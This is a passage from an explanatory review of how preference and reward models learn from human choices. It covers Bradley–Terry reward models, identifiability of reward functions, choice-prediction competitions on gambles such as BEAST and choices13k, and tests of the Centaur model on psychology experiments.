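*D* is a constant. The complexity term rises with the model's flexibility and falls as the number of comparisons grows, so more data can compensate for low connectivity as long as connectivity isn't zero. The bound assumes that the model could learn the true score function and that people follow the Bradley–Terry model.

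Simulations with 16 items broadly supported the theory. When Pukdee and colleagues kept the true ranking but spaced the scores evenly, which widened the smallest margins, accuracy rose, especially with little data. Making the losing responses in the training pairs nearly always terrible or nearly always excellent reduced connectivity, and accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low. Raising connectivity helped when margins were wide, but when margins were very small the model did badly either way.

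They then held the amount of data fixed and changed its source. They took 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets: HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focus on safety, and SHP and UltraFeedback. They trained a simple linear reward model on each set, using features from Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested all four reward models on the same UltraFeedback comparisons, which cover general requests.

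| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |

The choice of dataset changed accuracy by 8 percentage points. SHP had the smallest margins but far better connectivity than the two safety datasets, and the model trained on SHP did better than the models trained on those two. UltraFeedback had wide margins and fairly high connectivity.

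Four datasets are too few to show that these two properties caused the differences. HH-RLHF has about four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and slightly wider margins, but its model was no more accurate. The datasets also differ in other ways, such as who judged the responses, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of being the only in-distribution source. The test's correct answers came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so accuracy here measures agreement with that model, not with people. The experiment also doesn't show how many more SHP comparisons would have made up for the difference in source.

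### When more data leads to the wrong probabilities

The choice of data matters in another way if people do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. For example, three equally large groups of travellers might be choosing between a direct, a cheap and a flexible ticket. The first group ranks them in that order, the second ranks them cheap, flexible, direct, and the third ranks them flexible, direct, cheap. Two thirds of travellers then prefer direct to cheap, two thirds cheap to flexible, and two thirds flexible to direct. No set of scores for the three tickets fits all three majorities.

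Suppose the data contain only comparisons of direct tickets with cheap ones and of cheap tickets with flexible ones. A Bradley–Terry model will fit both comparisons perfectly but predict that 80% of travellers prefer direct to flexible, when the true figure is 33%. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the model will give the tickets equal scores and predict 50% for every pair.

More data of the same kind would not correct these predictions. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the approximation a Bradley–Terry model learns depends on how often each pair appears in the data. In a simulation, they raised the number of comparisons from 128 to about 131,000. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the simulated choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when they did not.

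This limit affects predictions directly, but a developer can remove it by changing the model. A model given each traveller's group could predict all three majorities. Pukdee and colleagues also explain that a Bradley–Terry model can represent the preferences if the preferred and rejected responses are statistically independent of each other for any given prompt. They warn that it may fit poorly when someone produced the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

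### Rewards that the same behaviour cannot distinguish

Even if the model of behaviour is correct, different preferences can produce the same data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues catalogue these ambiguities for people who take a series of actions with uncertain outcomes, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). A reward function assigns a number to every step, and the person cares about the total, with later rewards usually counting for less. For each type of data, Skalse and colleagues ask which reward functions would fit equally well even with infinite data.

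Some ambiguities are harmless. Suppose later rewards are not discounted, and one reward function adds 5 points when a traveller reaches a connecting airport and deducts 5 when the traveller leaves it, while an otherwise identical function does neither. Every complete journey has the same total under both, so comparisons of complete journeys cannot distinguish them. This does not matter if a developer only wants to choose between complete journeys. Skalse and colleagues propose judging an ambiguity by whether all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use.

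Other ambiguities change predictions. Suppose a traveller always prefers arriving on time for a meeting to arriving an hour late, and arriving an hour late to missing it. If arriving on time is worth 1 and missing the meeting is worth 0, arriving late could be worth 0.9 or 0.1 without changing any of these choices. But the two values predict different choices between a certain one-hour delay and a flight with an even chance of arriving on time or missing the meeting. The flight is worth 0.5, so the traveller should accept the delay if arriving late is worth 0.9 and take the flight if it is worth 0.1.

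Inconsistent answers can show how much more people value one option than another, whereas perfectly consistent answers show only the order of the options. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make more mistakes between options of similar value, so the frequency of each answer indicates how far apart the options are. This works only if people's mistakes follow the assumed pattern, and Skalse and colleagues note that it will not hold for many other kinds of noise.

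The most serious ambiguity appears when a model is used in a new environment. Suppose a flight arrives on time 80% of the time, and a traveller's choices show that it is worth 8 points more than the train. The traveller might value an on-time flight at 10 points and a late one at 0, for an average of 8. Values of 5 for an on-time flight and 20 for a late one also average 8, so they predict the same bookings. In winter, when only 40% of flights are on time, the first set of values makes the flight worth 4 points and the second makes it worth 14. If the winter fare also rose by the equivalent of 6 points, the traveller would take the train under the first set of values and fly under the second.

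Skalse and colleagues prove that behaviour in one environment doesn't determine the value of an action in another where its chances of each outcome differ. Whatever reward function produced the behaviour, and whatever values are chosen for such actions, another reward function fits all the old behaviour perfectly and gives the actions those values in the new environment. Even with unlimited data on behaviour in one environment, a developer can therefore have no guarantee about a model's predictions in another.

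More varied data can remove the ambiguity. If winter bookings showed that the flight was worth 4 points, only the values 10 and 0 would fit both seasons. A researcher could also ask travellers whether they prefer to arrive late or on time. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments, because many types of data from a single environment share the same ambiguities.

The theorem shows that a misleading reward function exists, but not that a model will learn it. A model with prior knowledge that hardly anyone enjoys a delayed flight would immediately rule out the values of 5 and 20. The result also applies only if the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself. The whole catalogue depends on people behaving exactly as the learning method assumes, which Skalse and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

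### Preferences when rationality is unknown

All these methods assume some relationship between what people want and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without such an assumption. For example, a traveller who always gets to the airport four hours early may enjoy airports, or may dislike them but greatly overestimate the risk of missing the flight. A helpful assistant should leave the traveller alone in the first case and offer reassurance in the second.

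Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer tries to split this behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", the process by which the person turns wants into actions, including every bias and error. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour. The simplest example is a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that behaviour. Watching the person in more situations does not help, because the observer already knows what the person would do.

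One might hope to exclude such strange explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any explanation has to generate the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Several absurd explanations come close to that minimum:

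- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and is perfectly irrational.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour also can't tell us whether a sensible explanation or its opposite is right. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program barely longer. So describing someone as liking comfort and pursuing it fairly well is about as simple as describing them as hating comfort and pursuing discomfort badly.

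Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the strength of this effect for each person and product. This is a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation. The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest, but they would need to know that explanation already.

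Armstrong and Mindermann propose to address the problem by adding what they call normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People presumably share such assumptions already, since they often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would be enough for an observer to infer the rest from data.

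The Bradley–Terry model makes an assumption of this kind, because it treats the option people choose more often as the one they value more. That excludes the reversed explanation, but it also means the model records every consistent bias as a preference. If travellers regularly arrive at the airport too early because they overestimate the risk of missing their flight, the model will treat the extra waiting as something they value.

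Unlike poor coverage, this ambiguity does not make choices harder to predict, since the argument assumes that the observer can already predict all of them. An airport deciding how many seats to put in its departure hall only needs to know when travellers will arrive. An assistant that plans a traveller's day also needs to account for why they arrive so early, which cannot be learned by recording more arrivals.

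## Large experiments on one kind of choice

Researchers have studied choices between gambles for more than 70 years, and have used them to measure how much data a preference model needs and how much of that data a good theory can replace. A list of payoffs and probabilities describes a gamble completely, so researchers can generate thousands of different problems at random and pay participants according to what they win.

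One problem might offer a choice between $2 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of losing $60. A model usually predicts the share of people who take the gamble. The standard measure of its accuracy is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and observed shares. The square root is easier to interpret because it gives the size of a typical miss, which is 10 percentage points for a mean squared error of 0.01.

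### A theory built from imagined outcomes

The best-known account of how people depart from expected utility is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. It assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses and give some probabilities too much or too little weight. In 2017, Ido Erev and colleagues published BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a theory that has predicted choices better.

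BEAST simulates people. Each simulated person values an option by adding its expected payoff, the average of one to three imagined outcomes, and some random noise. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) lists four "tools" for imagining an outcome:

- Draw an outcome at its true probability. In the example, nine draws in ten give the $10 win.
- Draw as though all outcomes were equally likely, so that half the draws give the $60 loss.
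- Consider only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss.
- Assume the worst outcome.

The gamble is worth $3 on average, a dollar more than the certain payment. A simulated person who uses the first tool will usually imagine winning $10 and take the gamble, while one who assumes the worst will take the $2. BEAST's prediction is the share of simulated people who take the gamble.

Only five numbers control how the simulated people vary. These numbers describe the population rather than any individual, and they stay the same for every problem. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) credits the theory with reproducing 14 well-documented anomalies in people's choices and with winning two prediction competitions, although other researchers had modified the versions that won.

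### The choice prediction competitions

The first of these competitions, CPC15, took place in 2015 and used 150 problems. Participants faced each problem 25 times, and after the first five choices they saw what both gambles had paid. In some problems, participants were not told the probabilities.

Standard machine-learning methods did very badly when given only the description of each gamble. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best of four such methods missed the observed shares by 23.5 points, compared with 9.9 for BEAST and 9.4 for the winner. No model based on prospect theory reached the top ten. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* uses CPC15 to argue that a research community can rely on the same few assumptions for decades even when others would predict better.

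A second competition, CPC18, had 210 training problems and 60 test problems, which the organisers kept secret until the deadline. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports the results as an equivalent number of observations, which is the number of people whose choices a researcher would have to average before the average predicted the next person's choice better than the model does.

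Suppose people are evenly split on a problem and each chooses once. The average of *n* people's choices typically misses the true share by 50/√*n* percentage points, which is 10 points for 25 people. If a model also misses by 10 points, its equivalent number of observations is 25. Halving its error would raise that number to 100.

The winner of CPC18 scored 23.7, so its prediction for a new problem was about as useful as asking 24 people. It fed BEAST's predictions, and features based on BEAST's components, into a machine-learning algorithm. An entry that relied heavily on BEAST and used no machine learning came second with 22.7. Only one of the 20 entries used no behavioural theory. It came 16th with a score of 15.2, which corresponds to a typical error about 25% larger than the winner's.

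Sixty test problems are too few to rank close competitors. The difference between first and second place could easily have been due to chance. Plonsky and colleagues found that 14 entries were not significantly worse than the winner. The theory-free entry did significantly worse, but it was only one entry, and another team might have done better without theory.

The choice of theory mattered a great deal. After the competition, Plonsky and colleagues compared BEAST with several older theories on problems with known odds and no feedback. This should have favoured the older theories, because BEAST's main assumptions concern feedback. The researchers fitted the older theories to 182 training problems of this type and tested all the theories on 48 others. They also gave each theory's predictions, along with the description of the gambles, to a random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision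 trees.

| Theory | Equivalent number of observations, alone | With a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| Prospect theory with random variation in choices | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Decision by sampling | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Prospect theory without random variation | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.6 | 3.7 |

Decision by sampling assumes that people judge an amount by its rank among amounts they remember. The priority heuristic assumes that they compare gambles one feature at a time, and it did worse than asking a single person. Machine learning improved every theory's predictions, but with so little data it could not make a weak theory strong. Prospect theory with a random forest still scored less than half as high as BEAST alone.

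### How many problems a theory is worth

Bourgin and colleagues built a theory into a neural network without designing any features by hand. They generated about 100,000 gamble problems, used BEAST to predict the choices in each, and trained a network on these predictions until it imitated BEAST. They call this starting point a cognitive model prior. They then continued training on real choices in very small steps, so that the network kept most of what it had learned from BEAST.

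The method improved on the best earlier results in both competitions. The typical error fell from 8.4 to 7.3 points on CPC15, and from the winner's 7.5 to 6.9 on CPC18. Once trained, the network needed only the description of the gambles as input. Without the prior, the same kind of network had a typical error of 27 points on CPC15.

Bourgin and colleagues collected the choices13k dataset to find out whether a prior still helps when data are plentiful. It contains 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems, from people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small paid tasks. The researchers set aside a fifth of the problems for testing and trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the rest.

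| Training problems | Reduction in mean squared error from the prior |
|---|---|
| about 100 | 0.023 |
| about 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| about 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| about 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| about 10,400 | 0.00002 |

The prior helped most when data were scarce. With about 100 problems, the network pretrained with the prior missed by 12.6 points and the one without it by 19.7. With 10,400 problems, both missed by 9.7. The pretrained network needed only about 420 problems to do slightly better than a random forest trained on the full set without any theory.

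These results also show roughly how much data a flexible model needs to overtake a theory. BEAST alone misses by about 16 points on choices13k. A network without the prior does worse with 100 problems and clearly better with 2,600, so it overtakes BEAST somewhere between the two. The comparison favors the network, because Erev and colleagues set BEAST's five numbers using laboratory participants, and a version adjusted to online workers would be harder to beat.

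Part of the remaining error comes from the test data, because each problem in choices13k has an average of only 16 participants. If people are evenly split and each person makes the same choice every time, the observed share will typically be 12.5 points from the true one. If each person's five choices on a problem are instead independent, the typical gap is 5.6 points. The networks' error of 9.7 points lies between these values, so the networks may already be close to the noise ceiling, which would explain why the prior stopped helping.

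However, the evidence that theory becomes unnecessary with 10,000 problems is mixed. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, trained the same type of network on choices13k. The pretrained version missed by 10.0 points on the test problems, and the version without pretraining missed by 11.4. Their random forest, which received psychological features such as how likely one gamble is to pay more than the other, missed by 10.1 points. Bourgin and colleagues' random forest, which lacked these features, missed by 11.9.

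In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case for keeping the theory. Their CPC18 winner, BEAST-GB, is named after gradient boosting, an algorithm that adds small decision trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. On two large datasets, BEAST-GB predicted choices better than neural networks trained on extensive data and better than dozens of behavioural models. The theory helped even where BEAST's own predictions were poor.

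The two methods use BEAST differently, which may explain the conflicting results. Pretraining sets only a network's starting weights, which enough new data can overwrite. BEAST-GB receives BEAST's prediction as an input for every problem, so it can keep that prediction where it is accurate and adjust it elsewhere. On CPC18, BEAST-GB's predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's, so most of the adjustments were small.

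### When greater flexibility pays

Peterson and colleagues used choices13k in 2021 to find out how complicated a theory of how people choose between gambles needs to be. They trained a series of neural networks with progressively fewer restrictions. In the more restricted networks, a gamble's value depended only on its own payoffs and probabilities, as in expected utility and prospect theory. In the least restricted network, it could also depend in any way on the other gamble. This network fitted the data best.

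*Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* describes the resulting theory, in which people appear to use a mixture of the strategies that earlier theories proposed. The mixture depends on details of the problem, such as its highest and lowest payoffs and how spread out the payoffs are. None of the older theories could account for much of this variation, even after the researchers used all the data to find the best possible version of each.

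A smaller experiment would probably have favoured a simpler theory. Thomas and colleagues tried the least restricted network on CPC15 but left it out of their comparison because it overfitted the training problems, even after pretraining on BEAST. Flexibility made predictions worse with laboratory data on at most 150 problems, but better with data on 10,000. A simple theory may therefore predict best in a study only because the dataset is small.

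### The bias in choices13k

Thomas and colleagues trained models on one dataset and tested them on the others. The laboratory problems and choices13k come from the same range of gambles, so if people behaved the same way in both, a model trained on choices13k, which is much larger, should do well on the laboratory problems. The table gives typical errors on test problems, in percentage points.

| Model | CPC15 | CPC18 | choices13k |
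|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 9.9 | 8.7 | 15.9 |
| Network with prior, trained on CPC15 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 16.6 |
| Network with prior, trained on choices13k | 11.7 | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| Network without prior, trained on choices13k | 13.9 | 15.4 | 11.4 |

A network with the same prior predicted laboratory choices much better after training on at most 150 laboratory problems than after training on more than 10,000 online ones. The networks trained on choices13k predicted laboratory choices worse than BEAST alone.

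To find the cause, Thomas and colleagues looked for the problems where the networks trained on the two datasets disagreed most. The raw payoffs and probabilities explained only 12% of the variation in this disagreement. Adding simple and psychological features raised the share explained to 58%. The most informative features described how much better one gamble was than the other.

The clearest cases involve stochastic dominance, in which one gamble is at least as likely as the other to pay any given amount or more. For example, a 50% chance of $20 dominates a 40% chance of $20. Hardly anyone who understands the problem has a reason to choose the second gamble. In CPC15, people chose the dominating gamble between 84% and 100% of the time on almost all such problems. In choices13k, the range was 62% to 97%.

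Thomas and colleagues suspected that online workers paid less attention than laboratory participants. To test this, they added two parameters to the network trained on laboratory data. The first is the share of people who guess at random. The second shrinks everyone else's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of choosing each gamble), which moves their choice probabilities closer to 50–50. The model fit best with 27.6% of people guessing and everyone else's log-odds at 62% of their laboratory size.

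If the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will pick the better gamble, the second adjustment reduces this to 86%. Since 27.6% of people are guessing and half of them pick the better gamble by chance, the final prediction is 76%.

These two numbers cut the typical error on the choices13k test problems from 16.6 to 12.4 points, closing more than half the gap with networks trained on choices13k. But they raised the error on CPC15 from 7.3 to 12.0 points, as one would expect if laboratory participants were paying more attention.

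The good fit does not prove that a quarter of the workers were guessing. Workers who misread some problems, or who got tired towards the end, could produce similar averages. The two numbers also don't explain some of the difference between the datasets. But the workers had little reason to think hard, since they were paid $0.75 plus a tenth of their winnings from one problem picked at random. Bourgin and colleagues had excluded people who chose the same side of the screen more than 80% of the time, but this does not catch someone who picks sides at random.

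Whether this matters depends on the use, as with the travellers who reach the airport too early. A company that predicts what hurried people will click on may want to include their inattention, but an assistant should not conclude that its user is nearly indifferent between a 50% and a 40% chance of the same prize. Thomas and colleagues could separate inattention from preference only because they had laboratory data for comparison and a rule about which gamble is plainly better.

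### New people and new lotteries

The datasets in that comparison differed mainly in who was choosing and under what conditions. In everyday use, the options change too. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) separates these two kinds of change using data from 44 subject pools, or groups of participants recruited for experiments. The pools come from 14 papers and average about 2,750 observations each.

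Each observation is a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed payment that a person considers as good as a given lottery. If someone considers $3 as good as a 50% chance of $10, their certainty equivalent for that lottery is $3. Andrews and colleagues compared expected utility and prospect theory with two flexible algorithms, a random forest and kernel regression, which predicts mainly from the most similar lotteries in the training data.

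When training and test data came from the same pool, the flexible algorithms did better than both theories in 38 of the 44 pools. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% larger than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% larger.

The researchers then fitted each model to one pool and tested it on another. They divided the resulting error by the lowest error that any model achieved when fitted directly to the test pool. A value of 1 means training on other people added no error, and a value of 2 means it doubled the error. The middle 90% of results ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The two did equally well in favourable cases, but the random forest's bad cases were much worse.

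The random forest does not seem to have transferred badly because it had learned peculiarities of one group of people. Andrews and colleagues tested this explanation with data from 30 countries, where participants had priced the same 27 lotteries in all but one pool, which used 23 of them. The ranges of transfer error for the theories and the algorithms were indistinguishable, so differences between people in different countries hurt every model about equally.

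An example from the paper shows why new lotteries are different. Suppose the only training observation is that a person values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree can't learn to distinguish lotteries from one observation, so it predicts $3 for all of them. Expected utility uses the observation to estimate how much the person dislikes risk. For a lottery that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, it predicts a value just under $11. The decision tree still predicts $3, although the lottery can't pay less than $10.

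The paper also checks whether the lotteries alone can predict how much worse the random forest will do than prospect theory. Using only facts about the training lotteries, such as the average and spread of the prizes, a statistical model cut the error in predicting this ratio by about 60%. A model that also used facts about the test lotteries cut it by 70%. Neither model had any information about how people had valued the lotteries.

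Three pools were especially poor training data because the prizes were the same in every lottery and only the probabilities varied. The random forest's error was predicted to be about 5.5 times that of prospect theory when it was trained on one of these pools, and 1.4 times when it was trained on one of the others. A larger sample from one of these three pools would not have helped, because the prizes still would not have varied. Training on three pools instead of one narrowed the gap between the algorithms and the theories.

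Together with the results on choices13k, this suggests that a theory helps a model much more with new options than with new people. BEAST missed by 8.7 points on CPC18's test problems but by 15.9 on choices13k, where the problems came from the same range and the participants were different. A theory relates one lottery to another, so choices between some lotteries can help predict choices between others. But it can't predict how attentive or cautious a new group of people will be, so researchers have to measure that. Thomas and colleagues captured much of the change with just two numbers, so a small sample of the new group's choices may be enough to adjust a model that otherwise predicts well.

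This comparison is limited because Andrews and colleagues tested only two flexible algorithms, with default settings, and gave neither any theory. A hybrid might combine the accuracy of a flexible algorithm with the reliability of a theory. Plonsky and colleagues (2025) report that BEAST-GB generalises well to experimental contexts absent from its training data. They found that it even did better than direct empirical generalisation, which uses the choices people made in one context as the prediction for another.

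### Strategic games and moral dilemmas

Large experiments on other kinds of choice have also found patterns that earlier theories missed. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* reports a study of matrix games, in which two players each pick an option and a table gives the payoffs for every combination, so the best choice depends on what the other player will do. The dataset has over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games, or about 38 decisions per game.

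A neural network trained on these decisions predicted them better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour. The researchers then modified the network to make it interpretable and found that how well people respond to their opponents, and how well they reason about what those opponents will do, depends heavily on the complexity of the game. A theory that assigns each person a fixed level of skill will therefore mispredict some games, however precisely that level is estimated. For the same reason, training data must cover games of different complexity.

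With a fixed budget, researchers can study more problems or collect more answers per problem. Choices13k and the matrix-game dataset both cover many problems with relatively few answers each, so the observed share of people choosing each option in any single problem is imprecise. A flexible model can compensate by combining evidence from similar problems. *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) turns this into a method for improving theories.

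They used part of the data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid hitting one of two groups. The site had collected roughly 40 million decisions. Suppose ten visitors saw a dilemma and seven chose to spare the first group, while a theory predicts an even split. The theory may be wrong, or the result may be chance, since ten people who are each equally likely to choose either group will split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time.

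With enough data, a neural network can predict the share of people who would choose each option in a dilemma more accurately than the few recorded answers to that dilemma can. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared a simple theory with the network's predictions instead of the raw answers. Large disagreements pointed to patterns that the theory should have captured. A theory that added up the value of each life improved when the researchers added principles for comparing groups, for example by age or sex.

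The website's visitors chose to take part and faced no consequences, and every dilemma followed the same format. If they answered differently than they would act in a real emergency, a theory revised in this way would reproduce those answers.

### How far results from one task extend

Other kinds of choice probably require more data than gambles do. Twelve numbers describe each problem in the competitions, so 10,000 random problems cover the possible combinations fairly well. A hotel booking involves location, noise, price, reviews and many other details, some of them in words or photographs. A model that had to learn from scratch how these details affect people's choices would presumably need far more than the few hundred to few thousand problems that a network needed to outperform BEAST.

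Researchers also have an unusually good theory of how people choose between gambles, BEAST. For most everyday choices, nobody has a model that predicts as well, so a developer would have to start from a weaker theory and would save much less data. In CPC18, replacing BEAST with the better version of prospect theory halved the equivalent number of observations, even though economists had spent decades refining that theory.

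The failures on laboratory participants and on new prizes happened even though the task stayed the same. In both cases, a modest amount of data from the kinds of people or lotteries missing from the original dataset would probably have helped more than doubling its size.

A dataset of gambles cannot show whether a model that has learned how people treat risk would also predict how they share money or learn from experience. Testing that requires training data from many different tasks.

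## Models trained on hundreds of experiments

Centaur is a language model that predicts people's choices in many kinds of psychological experiment, including gambles, memory tests and games that require planning. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They rewrote the 160 experiments in Psych-101 as text, with one document per participant. Each document contains the instructions, everything the participant saw, and every choice they made and its outcome.

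The researchers then fine-tuned Llama, which means they continued its training, on these documents. The model had to predict each choice from everything earlier in the document. Fine-tuning changed only a set of added parameters, equal in number to 0.15% of the model's original parameters. The researchers went through the data once because longer training led to overfitting.

The table gives the average error in nats per response. Each cognitive model is a theory designed for a particular task, such as prospect theory for gambles.

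| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story (magic carpets) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Repeated gamble with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur had the lowest error in every row, even for logical reasoning. It also predicted behaviour well in six other types of experiment absent from Psych-101, including moral decisions and economic games. Smaller models and the original Llama were less consistent.

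The comparison with cognitive models overstates Centaur's advantage, because Binz and colleagues gave each cognitive model one set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur's input includes a participant's earlier choices, so it can adapt to them. For the new experiments, they took the cognitive model's parameters from the most similar experiment in Psych-101. On the gamble with three options, the resulting model was barely better than guessing, which scores 1.10.

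Access to earlier choices also makes the test on new people easier than it sounds. Only the first prediction in each session is about someone whose choices Centaur has not seen. By the fiftieth, its input includes that person's 49 earlier choices in the same task.

Combining many experiments can make up for a shortage of data in one of them. In one experiment in Psych-101, fewer than 100 people chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings of each. That is too few to train a flexible model from scratch and use it to find flaws in a theory, as Agrawal and colleagues did with the Moral Machine. Binz and colleagues instead used Centaur to find where a simple theory of these choices went wrong, and the corrected theory fitted the data as well as Centaur did. This success is partly due to Llama, the model that was fine-tuned to make Centaur, which predicted this experiment slightly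 better than the standard cognitive model even before fine-tuning.

### Whether the models only copy earlier choices

People often repeat their earlier choices. In choices13k, for example, each participant chose five times on every problem, so a model could predict the later choices fairly well without using the payoffs, by assuming that the person would stick with the same gamble. This shortcut would fail in a new situation, where there is no earlier choice to copy.

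Several critics argue that Centaur works largely in this way. Oh and Gobet report that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when Xie and Zhu (2025) gave it only the history of choices, and that Liu and Ding (2025) found that removing the task instructions made little difference. Each of the two studies covered four experiments.

Oh and Gobet tested the criticism more widely by removing parts of the text in stages and measuring how well eight smaller versions of Centaur, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, could still predict choices in 27 experiments. A score of 1 means a model predicted as well as it did with the full text, and 0 means it did no better than guessing.

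| What the model could read | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Choices, with vague placeholders for what the participant saw and the outcomes | −0.12 |
| Choices only | −0.26 |

The placeholders were phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", so the text kept its layout but lost its content. This step accounted for about three quarters of the total loss. The models therefore use what participants saw as well as the choice history. The shortcut of using the choice history alone does work in some experiments, including the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu examined.

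The scores below zero make the size of the loss hard to interpret. Giving every option the same probability would score 0, so the models must have given high probabilities to options people didn't choose, presumably because their training included no text like this. Some of the drop may therefore come from the unfamiliar text rather than the lost information. Training a separate model only on choice histories would show more clearly how much those histories can predict.

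The small effect of removing the instructions supports Liu and Ding. In most experiments, the choices and outcomes probably reveal what the task is, so a model can predict people's choices without the instructions. This could cause errors if someone changed only the instructions. For example, a model might predict that people will keep collecting points after the experimenter has told them to avoid points.

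Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In one experiment, participants saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The sets were random, so their order should not affect the next prediction, and shuffling them hardly changed it. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) reviews evidence that standard language models often lack this kind of consistency. In another experiment, participants chose between money now and more money later. Each offer depended on the previous answer, so order should matter, and shuffling the trials did change the predictions. Two experiments are too few to show how often the models treat order correctly.

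Centaur was also tested in simulations where it continued from its own earlier choices, with no human choices to copy. In a repeated gamble with two options, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. It also explored uncertain options about as much as people did.

### More people in the same experiments

Oh and Gobet also trained models on the nested subsets of Psych-101 described in the first section. For the largest, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, successive doublings of the data reduced the error on new people by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats. Working back from the final error gives the following curve.

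| Share of Psych-101 | Training participants per experiment (average) | Error in nats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.647 |
| 1/16 | 21 | 0.555 |
| 1/8 | 42 | 0.539 |
| 1/4 | 85 | 0.526 |
| 1/2 | 169 | 0.517 |
| All | 338 | 0.509 |

Two thirds of the improvement came from the first sixteenth of the data, or about 21 people per experiment.

These gains roughly follow a power law in which each doubling of the data reduces the error by about 80% as much as the one before. If that continued, the error would level off near 0.48 nats, and getting halfway from 0.509 to that level would take eight times as much data, or about 85 million choices. This extrapolation is rough because it relies on four small, rounded numbers, but it supports Oh and Gobet's conclusion that more participants of the same kind would add little.

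The curve may be flattening because the models are close to the noise ceiling. Eight models of very different sizes, from the Qwen3 and Llama families, had similar errors after training on the full dataset, between 0.509 and 0.537 nats. Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur, which is five times the size of their largest model, had an error of 0.524.

The training method may also limit accuracy. Like Binz and colleagues, Oh and Gobet fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters. When they added more of these, a 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 0.513 nats, slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter model with few added parameters. Oh and Gobet acknowledge that Psych-101 may contain patterns that this kind of fine-tuning cannot extract. If so, a better method could lower the error without new data.

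### Experiments the models had not seen

Oh and Gobet tested the same eight models on 18 experiments that were not in Psych-101. Their errors ranged from 0.788 to 1.033 nats. This spread of 0.244 is almost nine times the spread on known experiments. The larger models in each family did clearly better.

Some of this difference comes from three of the new experiments, in which participants could give numerical answers on a long scale. This made both the errors and the differences between models large. Oh and Gobet also report a measure that excludes these experiments and adjusts for the number of options, on which guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The eight models scored between 0.45 and 0.48 on known experiments and between 0.26 and 0.45 on new ones, so they do differ on new experiments, but less than the figures in nats suggest.

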